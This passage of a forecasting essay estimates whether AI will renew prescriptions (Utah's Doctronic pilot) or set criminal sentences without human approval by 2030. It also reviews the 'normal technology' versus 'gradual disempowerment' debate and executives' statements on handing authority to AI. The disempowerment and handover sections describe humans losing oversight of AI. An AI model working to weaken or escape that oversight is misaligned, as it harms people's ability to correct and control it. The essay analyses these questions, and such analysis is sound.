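The first number is high because renewing a prescription mostly means checking guidelines, and because AI has lately improved faster than most forecasters expected, as Benjamin Todd's scoring found. The evidence from Utah's pilot is encouraging but thin. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6% of all cases. The reviewers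 were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. Physicians also disagree with each other, so some of the 6% may not be mistakes. Doctronic could reduce real mistakes by having the AI refer more patients to a doctor, but the AI would then renew fewer prescriptions.

I give permission a probability of 0.6, partly because supporters need to win in only one state. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to Utah's medical licensing board in June asking it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. A rule requiring a physician to approve every renewal would satisfy many doctors, but it would make the answer to this question no. Utah's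 waiver is also temporary, and only a permanent rule counts here.

The last number, which covers use, is the most uncertain. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) cites doctor shortages and the cost of renewals as problems the pilot addresses, and its list of 192 drugs includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients pay Doctronic $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026). That is cheap, but many people with a regular doctor can already get a renewal by sending a message. If only Utah changed its permanent rules, a million renewals in a year would require more than one for every four of its roughly 3.5 million residents.

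### Criminal sentencing by the end of 2030

A comparable question about courts is whether, by the end of 2030, software in any US state will have set the sentence in at least 1,000 criminal cases with no judge approving each one. The question should exclude fines from traffic cameras, or it might already be settled. An illustrative forecast is

0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03

The 0.95 needs a definition, because no one can look up the correct sentence for a burglary. One workable test would copy the MYCIN study and have experienced judges rate sentences without knowing which came from software. Current AI models can read a case file and apply sentencing guidelines, so it would be surprising if they did much worse than judges on such a test by 2030. But the ratings would measure agreement with what judges already value, which may not be what the public wants from a sentence.

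The estimate for permission is only 0.1, and even that may be too high. A legislature would have to pass the law, which would then have to survive appeals heard by judges, whose own work it gave away. The 0.3 estimate for use is based on risk scores in Kentucky, Virginia and Pennsylvania, where judges drifted back to their old habits or ignored the scores. Defence lawyers would also challenge every sentence in the early cases.

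The next table shows what each forecast would become if one of its three links were certain and the other two stayed the same.

| | Forecast | AI certainly good enough | Certainly permitted | Certainly used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewal | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Criminal sentencing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

When a forecast multiplies several factors, increasing the smallest one can raise the result the most. For prescriptions the smallest factor is use, closely followed by permission, and for sentencing it is permission by a wide margin, so news of a better AI model should barely change either forecast.

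A permanent law in any state would raise the forecast for prescriptions from 0.27 to at least 0.45. The chance of use would rise if a large pharmacy chain or insurer offered the service to its customers. If Utah let its waiver lapse without a replacement, the chance of permission might fall to 0.2 and the forecast to 0.09. The death of a patient after a bad renewal would probably lower the chances of both permission and use.

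Anyone forecasting whether AI will sentence defendants should watch appeal courts and legislatures. If AI does enter sentencing, it will probably be by consent, as in construction disputes where the parties can choose an AI arbitrator. If a state let people charged with minor offences choose to be sentenced quickly by software, the chance that AI sentencing is permitted would rise sharply. The chance that it is used might too, because some defendants would rather not wait months for a hearing.

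A 3% forecast for software sentencing defendants without a judge is compatible with software drafting most criminal sentences by 2030. This would require no new law, and a judge who signed each draft unchanged would have moved from level 2 to level 3 unnoticed.

### Slow adoption or competition

Both forecasts assume that limits on permission and use will keep holding AI back. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building a product with it, getting people to use it, and reorganising work around it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to see large gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

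"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict what people will do, including criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that complicated models can fail in ways that tests miss. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

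Competition might tempt companies to skip such caution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that industries have often raced to cut corners on safety, and that regulators have ended many of these races by making companies pay for the harm. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise and Uber's driverless unit. But self-driving cars are a favourable example for their argument, because crashes are widely reported and officials can quickly revoke a permit, while few people hear about a wrongly refused loan.

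Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to erode human control even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system plotting to take over. Firms that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive, and lose business to firms that don't. The winners use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, so the rules loosen. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so fewer people can take the work back. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits instead of wages have less reason to listen to their citizens.

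The two sides disagree about whether the links in the chain stay independent over time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so a better model can't remove them. Doctors, for example, face malpractice suits, professional codes and device regulation. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that money can change these limits. If they are right, use in one industry raises the chance of permission in the next, and a forecaster who keeps the probability of permission at 0.1 every year will eventually be badly wrong.

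Each side's view fits some of the historical cases. London's futures traders lost their pit to a competitor they couldn't regulate, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. European airlines have kept the second pilot despite strong reasons to cut costs, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The two cases differ in whether the rule covered every competitor that customers could reach. Sentencing looks like the airline case, since a defendant can't move to a cheaper court abroad. Military decisions look more like the futures pit, because no regulator stands above rival states. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

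Like Kulveit and colleagues, they don't expect level 2 to last in work that involves many quick decisions. They think that having a person review and approve every AI decision usually either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe system that skips the review. They would rely instead on audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, which is roughly how stock markets now control trading programs.

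Critics have attacked both positions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. That assumption seems fairly safe for a forecast to 2030 but is bolder over several decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that adoption is slow where safety is at stake but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using such points to play down AI's impact.

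Neither theory will be settled by 2030, partly because Kulveit and colleagues give no date for their scenario. Forecasters can still watch for the scenario's early steps, above all legislators repealing laws like California's or Illinois's after lobbying by companies that gained from AI elsewhere.

### The argument among company leaders

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies began arguing publicly about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). Mills also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in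 many other cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern but is more open to letting it finish particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free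 will'*). Axios stood by its original report.

Amodei's distinction between doing tasks and governing people works well for prescriptions, since renewing a blood-pressure pill is a task and doesn't govern anyone. It works less well for sentencing, because software could do the whole task of choosing a sentence, but that choice is also one of the strongest powers a government has over a citizen. The same is true of decisions about parole, welfare payments and deportation. Amodei also said that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, which seems to count against letting software sentence people on its own, however accurate it is.

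These statements are weak evidence about what will happen. All the companies compete for customers and for politicians' goodwill, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions feeds a political backlash. None of the leaders said which decisions AI should make at which level by what date, so nobody can score their statements. Amodei's own test is better than any of the quotations because a forecaster can check whether a company's products ask a person before they act, and whether that changes between versions.

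Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry expect machines to take charge, whether or not those people like the idea. "People share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a lecture that he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and that The Harvard Crimson covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In terms of the chain, such people treat permission and use as certain. But legislators and customers decide both, and they might stop resisting if enough of them believed the outcome was inevitable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is gloomier. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan, and that the only alternative he finds tolerable is not to build superintelligent AI.

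### How far the old cases apply to current AI

Unlike current AI, each of the older machines did one narrow job, and the buyers were mostly professionals or their employers. Both differences matter for these forecasts.

When machines could do only narrow tasks, professionals could move to other work. Airline pilots took over what remained of the flight engineer's work, and librarians turned from finding answers to interpreting them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with a calculator, which did the arithmetic but left a person to decide what to calculate. An AI model that can also make that decision may be able to take over whatever work professionals move to next.

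Even products that use general AI are often narrow. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions from a fixed list and refers unusual cases to a doctor, because that was what Utah would allow. Regulators approve one use at a time, so a general model still needs separate approval for each drug and each court. Generality probably makes AI more likely to be good enough and cheaper to use, but it helps much less with getting approval.

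Direct sale to clients is a bigger change, though it isn't new. Americans were buying tax software and Quicken Family Lawyer in the 1990s, and anyone could use a search engine without asking a librarian. The clients who chose these tools had little interest in protecting the profession. Direct access makes the most difference when clients can act on the answer themselves, as with a lease or a tax form. A patient can ask a chatbot which drug to take, but a pharmacist won't hand it over without a valid prescription. No one can act as their own sentencing judge, so bail is a better guide to sentencing than Sedasys is to prescription renewal, where patients now pay the AI company themselves.

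Current AI also reaches people faster. People had years to get used to home computers while prices fell, but a new AI ability can appear overnight in a product that hundreds of millions of people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor agree but argue that access isn't the same as use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day.

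A forecaster who isn't sure whether the old pattern still holds can make one forecast for each possibility and average them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they turn out to be wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong, which is a reason to change several links together instead of nudging each one a little. Suppose the chance that the old pattern has broken down is 30%, and that in that case the chances of permission and use would be 0.8 and 0.8 for prescriptions and 0.3 and 0.5 for sentencing (all invented figures). The forecasts become

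prescriptions: 0.7 × 0.27 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.36

sentencing: 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.06

Allowing for doubt about the analogy doubles the forecast probability of delegating sentencing to AI by 2030, but it remains very unlikely. For prescriptions, the same adjustment adds about nine percentage points.

The 30% should also change as new evidence appears. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole argument is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. The evidence would be even more direct if a state dropped its limits on AI in medicine because patients were buying prescriptions from companies across the border, since competition would have changed the rule itself.
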